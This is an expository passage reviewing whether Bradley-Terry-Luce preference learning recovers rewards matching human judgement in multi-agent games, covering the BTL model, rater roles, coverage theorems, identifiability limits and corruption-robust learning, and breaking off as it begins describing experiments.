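# Can Bradley-Terry-Luce preference learning recover a reward that matches human judgement in multi-agent games?

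## The question, the preference model and the games

Preference-based learning trains agents on tasks for which nobody has a good scoring rule. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, a number for every step the agent takes, and an algorithm searches for a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible. In preference-based learning, a person picks the better of two stretches of behaviour. An algorithm infers a reward from many such picks and then trains a policy on it. Developers of large language models use the same idea under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

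Most of what researchers know about Bradley-Terry-Luce preference learning comes from settings with a single agent. Games with several agents are a newer and much smaller field. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, call research on it "remarkably limited". The field has proofs and good benchmark results, but nearly all the preferences behind those results came from a program that read the game's own score, or from a language model, rather than from people. It is therefore still open whether the inferred reward would agree with human judgement, and the question needs clarifying before anyone could answer it.

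### From two clips to a trained policy

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built the version of preference learning that most later work follows. Their agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. The current policy acts and produces trajectories, which are records of what the agent observed and did. The system cuts out two clips of one to two seconds each and shows them to a person, who picks one, calls it a tie, or says the two can't be compared. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards incomparable pairs. A neural network then fits a reward to all the answers so far, the policy trains on the predicted reward, and the updated policy produces new clips. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from non-experts was enough to learn most of the game and robot tasks. About an hour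 was enough for some behaviours that nobody knew how to score by hand, such as a backflip.

The fitting step needs an assumption about how a reward turns into a choice. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. Write R(τ) for the return of a trajectory τ, meaning the sum of the rewards over its steps. The probability that a rater prefers τ to another trajectory τ′ is then

P(τ ≻ τ′) = exp R(τ) / [exp R(τ) + exp R(τ′)] = σ(R(τ) − R(τ′)),

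where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. Take two plays with returns of 5 and 3. The exponentials are about 148.4 and 20.1, and 148.4/168.5 is about 0.88, so the rater picks the better play 88 times in 100 and the worse one 12 times. Returns of 105 and 103 give exactly the same figure, because only the difference enters. A difference of zero gives a coin flip, and a difference of 4 gives about 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

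Maximum likelihood runs the formula backwards. For a candidate reward r, add up the log-probabilities of the choices that raters actually made,

L(r) = Σ ln σ(Rᵣ(chosen) − Rᵣ(rejected)),

and keep the r with the highest total. If 100 raters see the same pair and 88 pick the first play, the best-fitting difference in return is ln(88/12), or about 2. If all 100 pick the first play, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows and there is no finite best answer, which is one reason to add a term that keeps rewards small. In practice nobody shows one pair to 100 people. The network sees many pairs once each and carries what it learns from one pair over to similar ones.

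*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares the formula to the binary logit used in economics and concludes that preference comparisons determine only differences in reward, and only over the kinds of trajectory that the data cover. Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people keep making mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This correction lowers the 88% in the example to about 84%.

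### Games with several players

The standard formal model of a game played over many steps is the Markov game. All players see the current state and act at the same time. Their joint action determines each player's reward and, possibly with some randomness, the next state. The game ends after a fixed number of steps, and each player's return is the sum of that player's rewards.

In a cooperative game all players share one reward. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) assumes that the labels in such a game follow the BTL formula with a single team reward, but it does not fit that reward directly. Its algorithm instead uses the likelihood to learn a Q-function, roughly an estimate of the return that follows from each joint action in each state, and derives the players' policies from it. Each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward, so the learned Q-function still implies a team reward.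 In a general-sum game each player has their own reward, and these rewards may coincide, conflict or do some of both. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies this wider setting. It assumes that each pair of trajectories has one label per player, and that each player's labels follow the BTL formula with that player's own returns. Nika and colleagues set up their data the same way.

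An invented game shows why the choice matters. Two cooks, A and B, share a kitchen for one round, and each can either help with the common order or coast. Each cell lists A's points, then B's.

| | B helps | B coasts |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 3 |
| **A coasts** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In this game, the equilibrium is for both cooks to coast. If B coasts, A gets 1 by coasting and 0 by helping, and the same holds for B if A coasts. Both helping isn't an equilibrium, since either cook could go from 2.5 to 3 by coasting instead.

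The Nash gap measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium. For each player, take the best return that player could get while the others stay as they are, subtract the return the player actually gets, and add up the results:

Gap(π) = Σᵢ [maxᵢ′ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)],

where Vᵢ is player i's expected return, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies, and the maximum runs over player i's alternatives πᵢ′. When both cooks help, each could gain 0.5, so the gap is 1. When both coast, it is 0.

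Suppose instead that each cook's reward is the team total, and the rest of the game stays the same. The total is 5 when both help, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does, so the only equilibrium is for both to help. An algorithm that perfectly recovered the cooks' separate rewards and then solved for equilibrium would have neither cook helping, while the same algorithm with a perfectly recovered team reward would have both helping. A low Nash gap therefore shows only that each player has little to gain by deviating alone, and a person watching could still think the play was bad.

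### Whose comparison is it?

A single-agent task usually has one reward to recover, but a multi-agent game has at least three candidates: a reward for each player, a reward for the team, and a reward for whatever an observer values in the play as a whole. The reward an algorithm recovers depends on who makes the comparisons and what criteria they use.

We compare two plays from the earlier kitchen example. In play 1 both cooks help, and in play 2 A helps while B coasts. We assume that every rater follows the BTL model exactly, and that the spectator scores each play as the team total minus one point for every point of inequality between the cooks.

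| Rater | Return of play 1 | Return of play 2 | Probability of preferring play 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook A, for own points | 2.5 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Cook B, for own points | 2.5 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Either cook, for the team | 5 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Spectator who dislikes unfairness | 5 | 0 | 0.99 |

These raters answer different questions, and none of them is wrong or noisier than the model allows. A real teammate might add another question by judging the partner instead of the play, asking whether B got in the way or was easy to predict, and no column of points measures that.

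Mixing the roles makes things worse. If half the labels come from A and half from B, play 1 wins about 65% of the time, and maximum likelihood returns a difference of about 0.62. The true difference is 2.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 2 for the team, so the fitted value matches none of them. Rawat argues more generally that pooling labels from people who differ applies an aggregation rule that nobody chose on purpose, rather than uncovering a neutral human preference. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) explains the problem in terms of noise. The BTL model allows for independent random errors, but not for raters whose preferences diverge or depend on context that the learner can't see. A rater's role in the game is that kind of context unless someone records it with the label.

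Existing projects have picked different roles, often without much comment. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the labels stand for players, one label each, though no person gave them. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that follows spoken-style instructions in 3D game worlds. People acted as spectators, watching recorded play and judging whether the player had carried out the instruction, or which of two recordings did so more successfully. The developers used these judgements partly to calibrate reward models. Whether a player carried out an instruction is a fairly narrow question, and asking spectators "which team played better?" would measure something else.

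### What would count as a match

Suppose the role is fixed. "The reward matches human judgement" can still mean several things, and people slide between them.

In the weakest sense, a reward matches human judgement if it predicts labels it wasn't fitted to. To test this, researchers hold back some human comparisons and check how often the person chose the play with the higher predicted return. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use a score that runs from −1 (the reward disagrees with every human choice) to 1 (it agrees with them all). Leaving ties aside, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. In one of their experiments, an expert, also an author of the paper, watched 148 pairs of clips from a lunar-landing game and picked the better landing in each. A reward that agreed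 with 111 of those picks and disagreed with 37 would score 0.5. Perfect agreement isn't always a sensible target, because if raters follow the BTL model and the returns in a pair differ by 2, even the true reward predicts only 88% of their answers for that pair.

Someone who wants to know which of ten agents is the best partner needs a different kind of match, in which the reward ranks agents as people do. This can be tested by averaging each agent's predicted return over many games and comparing the resulting order with the one people give after watching the agents or playing with them. Matching that order can be easier than predicting single labels, because random errors tend to cancel in the average. Systematic errors remain, so if a reward model overrates fast play in every pair, the fast agent will be just as overrated after a hundred more games.

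On the most demanding reading, a reward matches human judgement if people judge a policy trained on it to be good. Christiano and colleagues used a version of this test where no true reward existed. They started from a goal in plain language and asked a human how well the agent's behaviour fulfilled it. The test is demanding because training searches for high predicted reward, so it tends to find behaviour that the reward model overrates. Zhang and colleagues describe how this could happen in a cooperative game. Expert agents often follow a fixed routine in the first few steps, such as a particular move or signal. A reward model can learn to detect the routine, and since the experts usually win the comparison, its predictions on similar data will look excellent. But a policy trained on that reward is rewarded for the opening routine rather than for cooperating well.

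Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training kept the policy from exploiting weak spots like these, because raters saw the odd behaviour and marked it down. The multi-agent studies by Zhang, Bui, Nika and their colleagues are all offline. The algorithm learns only from a fixed set of recorded plays, so raters cannot correct the policy in this way.

Some evidence suggests that rewards that agree more closely with human labels produce better policies. In the lunar-landing study, 11 practitioners tuned a reward by hand to fit the expert's choices. Six could see their alignment score, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the five who couldn't. The difference is large, but the group was very small, the game had only one player, and landing rate doesn't measure how a person would judge the landing.

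None of these readings requires finding one exact reward function. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes. Rewarding the cooks for cooking a dish and rewarding them for serving it lead to very similar returns, because a full scoring cycle contains both, but the two rewards differ greatly at individual steps. An error measured at every step would penalize a reward model for a difference that no rater comparing whole plays would notice.

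### Where the labels come from

Preference labels are either human, given by people, or simulated, computed by a program from the environment score, which is the reward that the game's designers built in. The simplest way to simulate them, which Christiano and colleagues used as a point of comparison, is to always prefer the clip with the higher environment score and call a tie when the scores are equal. Zhang and colleagues add noise. They standardise the returns, multiply them by a steepness factor (5 in their list of defaults) and draw each label from the BTL formula. With that setting, a play one standard deviation better than another is preferred about 99% of the time. The figure drops to about 73% for plays a fifth of a standard deviation apart.

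Bui and colleagues use a cruder rule that doesn't need each trajectory's score. They compare trajectories from datasets of known quality, such as "poor", "medium" and "expert", and prefer the one from the better dataset, so a lucky trajectory from a poor team ranks below a clumsy one from experts.

The other source of preference labels is a large language model (LLM) such as GPT-4o, prompted with a written description of both plays. For battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, the description includes remaining health, shields and positions. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) describes a typical procedure, though for traffic signals rather than a game. The model assesses each segment separately against each objective and the overall goal. It then labels one segment as better or marks the pair as uncertain, and uncertain pairs are left out of the data. Rawat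 objects that LLM labels no longer trace back to any sample of people, only to whatever artefact produced them.

Researchers usually do without people because of the cost, which is sometimes a good reason. Zhang and colleagues draw ten pairs for every trajectory, or 384,000 pairs per dataset in their simpler test games. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per answer. At that pace, labelling each pair once would take 320 to 530 hours per dataset. The argument is weaker for other studies. Bui and colleagues use two thousand pairs per StarCraft task, which would take about 33 hours even at a minute a pair.

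Simulated labels are also fast to produce, so a researcher who wants to compare four datasets and three algorithms can regenerate them in minutes. But probably the best scientific reason to use them is that the true reward is known, because it is in the code. Zhang and colleagues can plot predicted against true reward, and anyone can check whether a trained team scores more. If only human labels were available, the predicted reward could be compared only with more human labels.

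Bui and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no human-labelled preference datasets existed for multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) describes a large dataset from a neighbouring field, with 57,239 preference pairs about the behaviour of language-model characters pursuing personal goals in a simulated society. Eight software engineers produced the pairs in four weeks, so the number of labels needed isn't the only obstacle. However, the simulation isn't a game with a score and an equilibrium, and only one engineer labelled each decision, so the data can't be used to measure how much two people would have agreed.

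### The open question

Simulated labels are convenient because they come with a known right answer, but this also limits what they can show. When a program draws labels from the BTL formula using the environment score, the learner's assumption about raters is true by construction, and the reward to be recovered is the score. Success shows that the algorithm works when both conditions hold. Either can fail when people provide the labels. Their choices may not follow the formula, and this mismatch between the learner's preference model and the process that produced the labels is called misspecification. Or their choices may follow the formula but reflect a reward other than the score, as with the spectator who minds that B is coasting. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix either problem.

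Suppose people in a stated role compare plays of a multi-agent game, and a reward is fitted to their choices with the BTL likelihood. The question is whether that reward predicts the same people's choices on new plays, ranks agents as they would, and produces policies they approve of. Existing theorems establish which plays a dataset must contain for an algorithm to find a near-equilibrium, assuming the labels follow the BTL model. Existing benchmarks show that trained teams do well by the environment score. Neither tests whether the learned reward matches human judgement.

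A weaker hope is that human labels would change the scores but not the ranking of methods, datasets or agents. We call this ranking transfer. If it holds, much of the simulated work remains useful, because researchers can keep using simulated labels to choose between algorithms and bring in people only at the end. If it doesn't, a method that leads the benchmarks may be the wrong one to use with human raters.

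## Theory of what can be recovered when the model is true

Even if every label follows the BTL formula, applied to a fixed reward for each player, an algorithm can still fail to find good policies. The recorded plays may leave out plays that matter, or several rewards may produce the same labels.

### Which plays the data must contain

Zhang and colleagues work with linear Markov games, in which a known list of d numbers, the feature vector ψ(s, a), describes each state s and joint action a. A player's reward at step h is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights θ, and the probabilities of the next state are linear in the same features. For small games this isn't much of a restriction, because any reward is linear if every combination of state and joint action has its own feature, equal to 1 for that combination and 0 otherwise (one-hot features).

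Now string together the features of all H steps of a play into one long vector ψ(τ). The return is a weighted sum of the entries, so fitting the BTL model becomes logistic regression on the difference ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′). If two plays agree on a feature, it drops out of the difference and the label holds no information about its weight. The preference covariance matrix records which differences the dataset contains:

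Σʳ = λI + Σ (ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′))(ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′))ᵀ.

The sum runs over all compared pairs, and the constant term λI keeps the matrix invertible. For a state and action with feature vector x, the remaining uncertainty about the reward is uᵣ = √(xᵀ(Σʳ)⁻¹x). With λ = 1 and a single feature that differs by 1 in every pair, the uncertainty at x = 1 is 0.1 after 99 pairs and 0.01 after 9,999. If the feature never differs, the uncertainty stays at 1.

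A similar matrix gives the uncertainty about transitions, u_P. It uses the features themselves instead of their differences, because each play on its own shows how the game moves from state to state. Summing both uncertainties over the steps of a typical play gives the total uncertainty for a set of policies. Zhang and colleagues define three kinds of coverage by which policies have a small total.

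| Coverage | Policies the data must cover | Action combinations needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | The Nash equilibrium | 1 |
| Unilateral | The equilibrium, and every case where one player deviates from it | 37 |
| Uniform | Every joint policy | 10,000 |

The example is a one-step game with four players, ten actions each, one-hot features and an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Each player can deviate from the equilibrium in nine ways, so there are 36 action combinations in which exactly one player deviates.

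With one agent, single-policy coverage is enough, because an algorithm that assumes the worst about anything the data don't show will still find a policy about as good as the covered one. Single-policy coverage is not enough in a game. A set of policies is an equilibrium only if no player would do better by switching to another policy, and data on the equilibrium alone don't show what happens when a player switches.

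### Two games with the same data

Zhang and colleagues prove this with two one-step games. The row player chooses b₁ or b₂ and wants a high number, while the column player chooses a₁ or a₂ and wants a low one.

| | Game 1, a₁ | Game 1, a₂ | Game 2, a₁ | Game 2, a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b₁** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **b₂** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In game 1 the equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). The row player would get 0 instead of 0.5 by switching to b₂, and the column player would concede 1 instead of 0.5 by switching to a₂. By the same reasoning, the equilibrium in game 2 is (a₂, b₂).

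Now suppose the dataset contains only the plays (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂). Both are worth 0.5 in both games, so every comparison is equally likely to go either way in either game. No number of labels can therefore identify which game was played, even though the data include the equilibrium of each.

Suppose the algorithm has the row player choose b₁ with probability p and the column player choose a₁ with probability q. The Nash gap is then 1 − (p + q)/2 in game 1 and (p + q)/2 in game 2. The two gaps add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1.

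This limitation would remain if the algorithm saw the actual points, because it would read 0.5 every time and learn no more than it does from preferences. Zhang and colleagues derive their result from an earlier one for ordinary offline learning. Anyone who has rewards can generate BTL labels from them, so a method that succeeded with labels would also succeed with rewards, and earlier work had ruled that out.

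Adding the play (a₂, b₁), in which one player deviates from the equilibrium, makes it possible to tell the two games apart. In game 1, this play wins 62% of comparisons against a play worth 0.5, and in game 2 it wins 38%. A majority vote over 100 such labels identifies the right game about 99% of the time.

One deviation is enough here because there are only two candidate games. If the game could be anything, a player might gain from any deviation missing from the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe unilateral coverage as both necessary and sufficient, although their impossibility theorem shows only that covering the equilibrium alone isn't enough.

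### The bound on the Nash gap

Zhang and colleagues show that unilateral coverage suffices by giving an algorithm and bounding its Nash gap. The algorithm fits each player's reward by maximum likelihood and keeps all the rewards close enough to the fit to be plausible. For any candidate set of policies, it uses the lowest plausible rewards to estimate what each player earns under those policies, and the highest to estimate what that player could earn by deviating. The difference between the two estimates, summed over players, is with high probability at least the true Nash gap. The algorithm outputs the policies that minimize this sum.

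If the data cover the equilibrium π* and its unilateral deviations, the estimated gap at π* is small. The output has an estimated gap no larger than that, and its true gap is smaller still. Written out, the bound is

Gap(output) ≤ 4 · max E[ C_P Σₕ u_P(sₕ, aₕ) + Cᵣ Σₕ uᵣ(sₕ, aₕ) ].

The expectation E is over plays in which one player follows some other policy πᵢ while the rest keep to π*. The maximum is over πᵢ, so it is set by the policy for which the data are weakest. Plays in which two players deviate at once don't appear in the expression, so the data needn't cover them. The brackets contain the uncertainties about transitions and rewards, summed over the steps, so longer games can build up more error. Ignoring logarithms, the multipliers C_P and Cᵣ are roughly dH and √(dH). The 4 arises because there are two estimates, each of which can be off by twice the uncertainty.

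The printed bound seems to be missing a factor for the number of players, because the Nash gap is a sum over players and Nika and colleagues include such a factor in their own bounds. A more practical limitation is that the algorithm has to search over joint policies, and Zhang and colleagues say it isn't computationally efficient. They use a different algorithm in their experiments, so those results can support the coverage condition but can't confirm the bound.

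### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Even if the data cover every play and each pair has infinitely many labels, the labels don't fully determine the reward, because they depend only on differences in return. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) therefore aims to learn the reward only up to a constant.

This constant is harmless if all games have the same length, since it raises the value of every policy equally, but it can be harmful if game lengths vary. Suppose raters compare only ten-step clips. Adding 1 to the reward at each step raises both returns by 10 and changes no label. But in a full game that can end early, a policy trained on this reward gets an extra 1 for each step it prolongs the game.

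The constant also causes a technical problem in Zhang and colleagues' bound. With one-hot features, every play has exactly one 1 at each step, so the difference between two plays' features sums to zero at each step. Comparisons therefore can't reduce the uncertainty about a constant added to all the rewards at that step, and uᵣ can't fall to zero. In the two-game example with λ = 1, uᵣ stays above 0.7 for both equilibrium plays however many labels there are. The natural fix is to count only uncertainty about differences. Nika and colleagues define unilateral coverage this way, using feature differences from reference plays, and their bound shrinks to zero with more data and computation when no labels are corrupted.

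Comparisons also don't determine how a return is split across time steps. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the likelihood is the same whether a reward model spreads the return over the play or puts all of it on the last step. A four-step play with a return of 2 could have rewards of 0.5 at each step, or 0, 0, 0 and 2. In theory this doesn't matter, because if two rewards give every possible play the same return, every policy has the same value under both, and the equilibria are the same.

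How the reward is split across steps matters more in training. Standard algorithms learn more slowly from a single spike at the end than from steady feedback. Many of them also discount later rewards, which makes the total value depend on the split. With a discount of 0.9 per step, 2 points count as 2 at the first step but as 1.46 at the fourth. Zhang and colleagues discourage spikes by penalising the squared change in predicted reward between neighbouring steps. The penalty is 4 for the play with the spike and 0 for the even split. This is a sensible aid to training, but the labels contain no evidence for the even split. In a game where points come only when a dish is served, the even split could be further from the environment score than the spike is.

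The labels also don't determine the reward's scale unless the learner knows how noisy the raters are. Suppose the probability that a rater prefers τ to τ′ is σ(β(R(τ) − R(τ′))), where β describes how consistently the rater answers. Returns of 5 and 3 with β = 1 give the same preference probabilities as returns of 50 and 30 with β = 0.1. The BTL model sets the scale by fixing β at 1, so reward is measured in units of the rater's noise.

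Multiplying one player's rewards by a positive number doesn't change that player's best replies, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. But it can make sums of rewards across players misleading. In the kitchen game, suppose cook A answers with β = 6 and cook B with β = 1, while the learner assumes β = 1 for both. The learner then recovers A's points multiplied by six. The recovered rewards add up to 17.5 when both cooks help and 18 when A coasts while B helps, whereas the true totals are 5 and 3. The recovered team reward therefore wrongly favours A coasting. Zhang and colleagues standardise the predicted rewards before adding them across players, which replaces the unknown scale with the spread of rewards in the dataset. That scale is also a convention, since the data could have had a different spread.

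### Why the noise matters

The learner also needs to know the link function, which turns a difference in return into a probability. Wang and colleagues prove that without this knowledge the optimal policy can be impossible to determine, even with two candidates.

In a hypothetical cooking game, a team can make a safe dish or attempt a hard one, which succeeds 30% of the time. Raters prefer the safe dish to a failure in 60% of comparisons, a success to the safe dish in 83%, and a success to a failure in 88%. Returns of 0 for a failure, 2 for the safe dish and 10 for a success fit these figures if the curve relating return differences to preferences is logistic with steepness 0.2. Attempting the hard dish then returns 3 on average, so the team should attempt it. But returns of 0, 4 and 10 fit equally well if the curve has a different shape, with 60% for a difference of 4, 83% for 6 and 88%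 for 10. The team should then make the safe dish, because it returns 4 while attempting the hard dish still returns 3 on average.

Wang and colleagues show that the optimal policy can also be indeterminate when raters always prefer the better play. In the example, all three figures become 100%, and any value between 0 and 10 for the safe dish fits the data. The BTL model infers how much better one play is than another from how often raters choose the worse one. Under the model, a play preferred 60% of the time is only slightly better than the alternative, and one preferred 99% of the time is much better.

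This means that large differences take many comparisons to measure. When two returns differ by 10, a BTL rater picks the worse play about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the learner has to estimate the size of the gap from those rare mistakes. Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of comparisons contains a factor of 1/α², where α is a lower limit on the slope of the link function over all possible differences. With differences up to 10, α is about 0.000045 for the logistic curve, so the factor is nearly half a billion. That is a worst-case figure, but it suggests that guarantees for long games with wide-ranging returns are weak even if raters follow the model perfectly.

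### Games with the same preferences

*Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) studies what can be recovered when comparisons show only which option is better, not how much better. Players in these games choose from a continuous range, such as speeds or prices. Each player can ask which of two of their own actions is better while the other players' actions stay fixed. The answer is correct with a fixed probability above one half, however much better one action is. Barakat calls two games ordinally equivalent if they give the same preferences in every such comparison.

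Learning theory for games often relies on external regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over all rounds by sticking to the best single action. A two-action version of the kitchen shows why preferences don't determine it. Cook A helps in every round, while B alternates between working fast and working slowly. Coasting would have earned A 1 point more when B is fast and 1 point less when B is slow, so A's regret over an even number of rounds T is 0. If the gain from coasting beside a fast partner is 3 points instead of 1, A's preferences in each round stay the same, but the regret becomes 3T/2 − T/2 = T.

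Barakat proves that in smooth continuous games, the same sequence of play can have zero regret in one game and regret that grows in proportion to T in an ordinally equivalent one. Ordinally equivalent games can also have different coarse correlated equilibria (CCE). A CCE is a probability distribution over joint actions, possibly coordinated by a shared signal, from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Whether a distribution is a CCE depends on players' average gains and losses across situations, and therefore on the magnitudes of those gains and losses. Barakat shows that if the action sets are closed and bounded, the only distributions that remain CCE in every ordinally equivalent game are mixtures of pure Nash equilibria. A pure Nash equilibrium, in which no player randomises, depends only on how each player ranks their options.

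These results are consistent with the coverage theorem. Under the BTL model, a gain of 1 point would be preferred 73% of the time and a gain of 3 points 95% of the time, so enough repeated labels would separate the two kitchens. Barakat draws the same contrast with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends BTL to rankings of several options. The comparison shows that standard theory relies heavily on the assumption that errors become rarer as the gap grows.

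Barakat proposes doing without the missing magnitudes instead of estimating them. Comparing an action with very slightly changed versions of it shows in which direction a player's outcome improves fastest, but not how fast. Each player therefore takes a step in that direction whose length doesn't depend on the size of the possible gain. For example, gradients of (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). Barakat defines a new measure, ordinal directional regret, from these directions alone, so smoothly rescaling the payoffs without changing their order doesn't affect it. Players who follow the exact directions keep this regret to the order of √T over T rounds against any opponents. When the method uses one noisy comparison per player per round, average regret also shrinks towards zero, but here it is measured for comparisons between actions a small fixed distance apart.

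There is a stronger result for ordinal potential games, in which a single function rises exactly when a player who changes action is better off. Games in which everyone shares one reward are an example. In ordinal potential games, the players' actions converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1. However, the method needs live answers to questions about chosen actions, so it can't run on a fixed set of recorded plays. It also never produces a reward to compare with human judgement.

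### When some labels are wrong

Nika and colleagues keep the BTL model for untouched labels but let an attacker inspect the whole dataset and arbitrarily change a fraction ε of the samples, including the trajectories, with ε below one half. Their algorithm estimates each player's reward with trimmed maximum likelihood, which fits the model to the samples it explains best and leaves out the rest. It then looks for policies with a small estimated Nash gap.

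The guarantee depends on coverage. With uniform coverage, the part of the Nash gap due to corruption grows almost in proportion to the corruption level ε. With unilateral coverage, it grows with √ε, so cutting corruption from 4% to 1% only halves it. Nobody knows whether the square root is unavoidable. In both cases, limited data also adds an error that shrinks as the dataset grows, but more data does not remove the corruption term.

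The near-linear rate may be much worse in practice than it looks, because its full version contains a factor that grows like eᴴ, about 22,000 in a ten-step game. The bound for unilateral coverage has H^2.5 instead, about 316. At 1% corruption, the near-linear guarantee could easily be the weaker one, depending on the other constants. Nika and colleagues ran no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how the algorithms perform on an actual game.

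Both algorithms are also computationally intractable, so Nika and colleagues offer a third that looks for a CCE instead of a Nash equilibrium. It has the same √ε dependence and a running time only somewhat worse than polynomial. This is a reasonable trade under the BTL model, but Barakat's theorem implies that using a CCE makes the result depend more on payoff magnitudes, because a change in payoffs can stop a CCE from being one even if preferences stay the same.

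The guarantee also covers some ordinary human error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This is like changing at most 5% of pure BTL labels, because a random answer often matches the one the rater would have given. A small systematic bias counts in the same way. If the model predicts that people will choose one play over another 88% of the time, but they do so only 80% of the time, changing about 8% of those labels would produce the same data. However, Nika and colleagues count a sample as corrupted if any player's label is wrong, so with four players and independent errors of 5% each, nearly 19% of samples are corrupted.

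### Asking the players

All the guarantees for recorded data depend on the right plays having been collected. Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning generalized Nash equilibria from pairwise preferences*, instead let the algorithm choose its queries. They study generalised Nash equilibria, where one player's choices can limit what the others may do, as when two cooks share a stove. The algorithm is given these constraints but not the players' objectives.

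The method starts with 50 random comparisons per player and fits a quadratic objective to each player's answers by logistic regression. It then computes the equilibrium of the fitted game, with a bonus for trying unexplored decisions, and asks each player to compare their part of it with a slightly randomised best reply, holding the other players' decisions fixed. It adds the answers to the data, refits the objectives and repeats, exploring less each time. The comparisons are therefore concentrated near the likely equilibrium, which is the only place the fitted objectives need to be accurate.

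In one set of tests, three or four players jointly controlled an unstable system, each with their own idea of which parts mattered most. After 200 rounds, the costs under the learned controllers differed from those at the true equilibrium by about 0.1% to 1.2% of the range of equilibrium costs. This took 250 answers per player, which a patient person could give. In the largest system, the players were still much further from their best replies than in the two smaller ones.

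Krupa and Bemporad acknowledge that they have no proof of convergence. The more important limitation here is that a program computed all the answers, without error, from known objectives. In the control tests, it selected whichever controller was closer to the player's best reply. A person watching the system run could see how well it performed, but not how close each controller was to the best reply.

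*Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also puts the comparisons inside the training loop, but for cooperating agents in a network. Each agent records a short stretch of play under the current policies and another under slightly perturbed ones, both limited to its own neighbourhood. It uses a rater's choice between the two to decide which way to adjust its policy, without any reward model. Dai and colleagues prove that the policies approach a stationary point, where small adjustments bring almost no improvement, though this may not be a good solution. They tested the method only in simulation.

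### If the labels come from somewhere else

All these methods assume that each label reflects a fixed objective of a known player or group. None of the theorems requires that objective to be the environment score, so if raters care about fairness and their choices follow the BTL formula, the theorems apply to a reward that includes fairness.

The coverage condition then refers to a different equilibrium, though. Suppose that agents trained on their own points record plays of the kitchen game, some with both cooks coasting and some with only one helping. These plays provide unilateral coverage for the equilibrium in which both coast. If the labels come from people judging for the team, the equilibrium is for both cooks to help, and the dataset contains no plays of it. A researcher who checks coverage using the environment score wouldn't notice that they are missing.

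People also deviate from the BTL formula in systematic ways, and less of the theory holds when they do. The two-game counterexample still holds, because no labelling of the two recorded plays based on their payoffs could distinguish the games. The positive half of the coverage theorem doesn't hold as stated, because the fitted magnitudes could be wrong by any amount. The guarantee against corruption still applies if these deviations change less than half of the samples, but the bound is useful only if they change very few.

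Barakat's method needs only that answers are right more often than not, however large or small the gap between the options. Krupa and Bemporad's algorithm also relies mainly on the order of the options, although they haven't tested it with wrong answers. But order is enough only when players compare the options they are choosing between. In a game with chance events, raters who compare single plays can rank success, the safe dish and failure perfectly, but that ranking doesn't determine whether the team should attempt the hard dish.

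In the worst case, no reward explains the choices. Raters might prefer fast play to tidy play, tidy play to fair play, and fair play to fast play, each 60% of the time. The best BTL fit would give all three the same return and predict that each wins half its comparisons. For such cases, Wang and colleagues use the von Neumann winner, a possibly randomised policy that raters prefer to any other policy at least half the time. It always exists, and in this example it chooses among the three styles at random. They take the concept from earlier work and apply it to one decision-maker with a single source of preferences. It could therefore suit a team judged by one group of raters, but it doesn't settle what to do when each player has their own preferences.

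## Experiments in games with simulated and LLM labels

The algorithm in the coverage theorem is too slow to run on a real game, so experimenters use neural networks and standard training methods instead. Zhang and colleagues tested reward recovery most directly, because they checked the learned reward against the environment score as well as measuring how well the trained agents played.

The experiments used four games. In Spread, agents try to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Tag, three pursuers chase a faster agent. In Reference, each of two agents has to reach a landmark that only the other one knows, so they need to communicate. These three games last 26 steps. The fourth is Overcooked, which lasts 400 steps.

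### From simulated labels to a trained team

Zhang and colleagues used three kinds of agent: experts trained on the environment score, rookies saved partway through that training, and agents that act at random. They recorded plays by four kinds of team: all experts, all rookies, all random agents, and experts with a single rookie. The last kind supplies the one-player deviations that unilateral coverage requires. All datasets for a given game have the same number of plays (960 in Overcooked, 38,400 in the others), so they differ only in their mix of teams.

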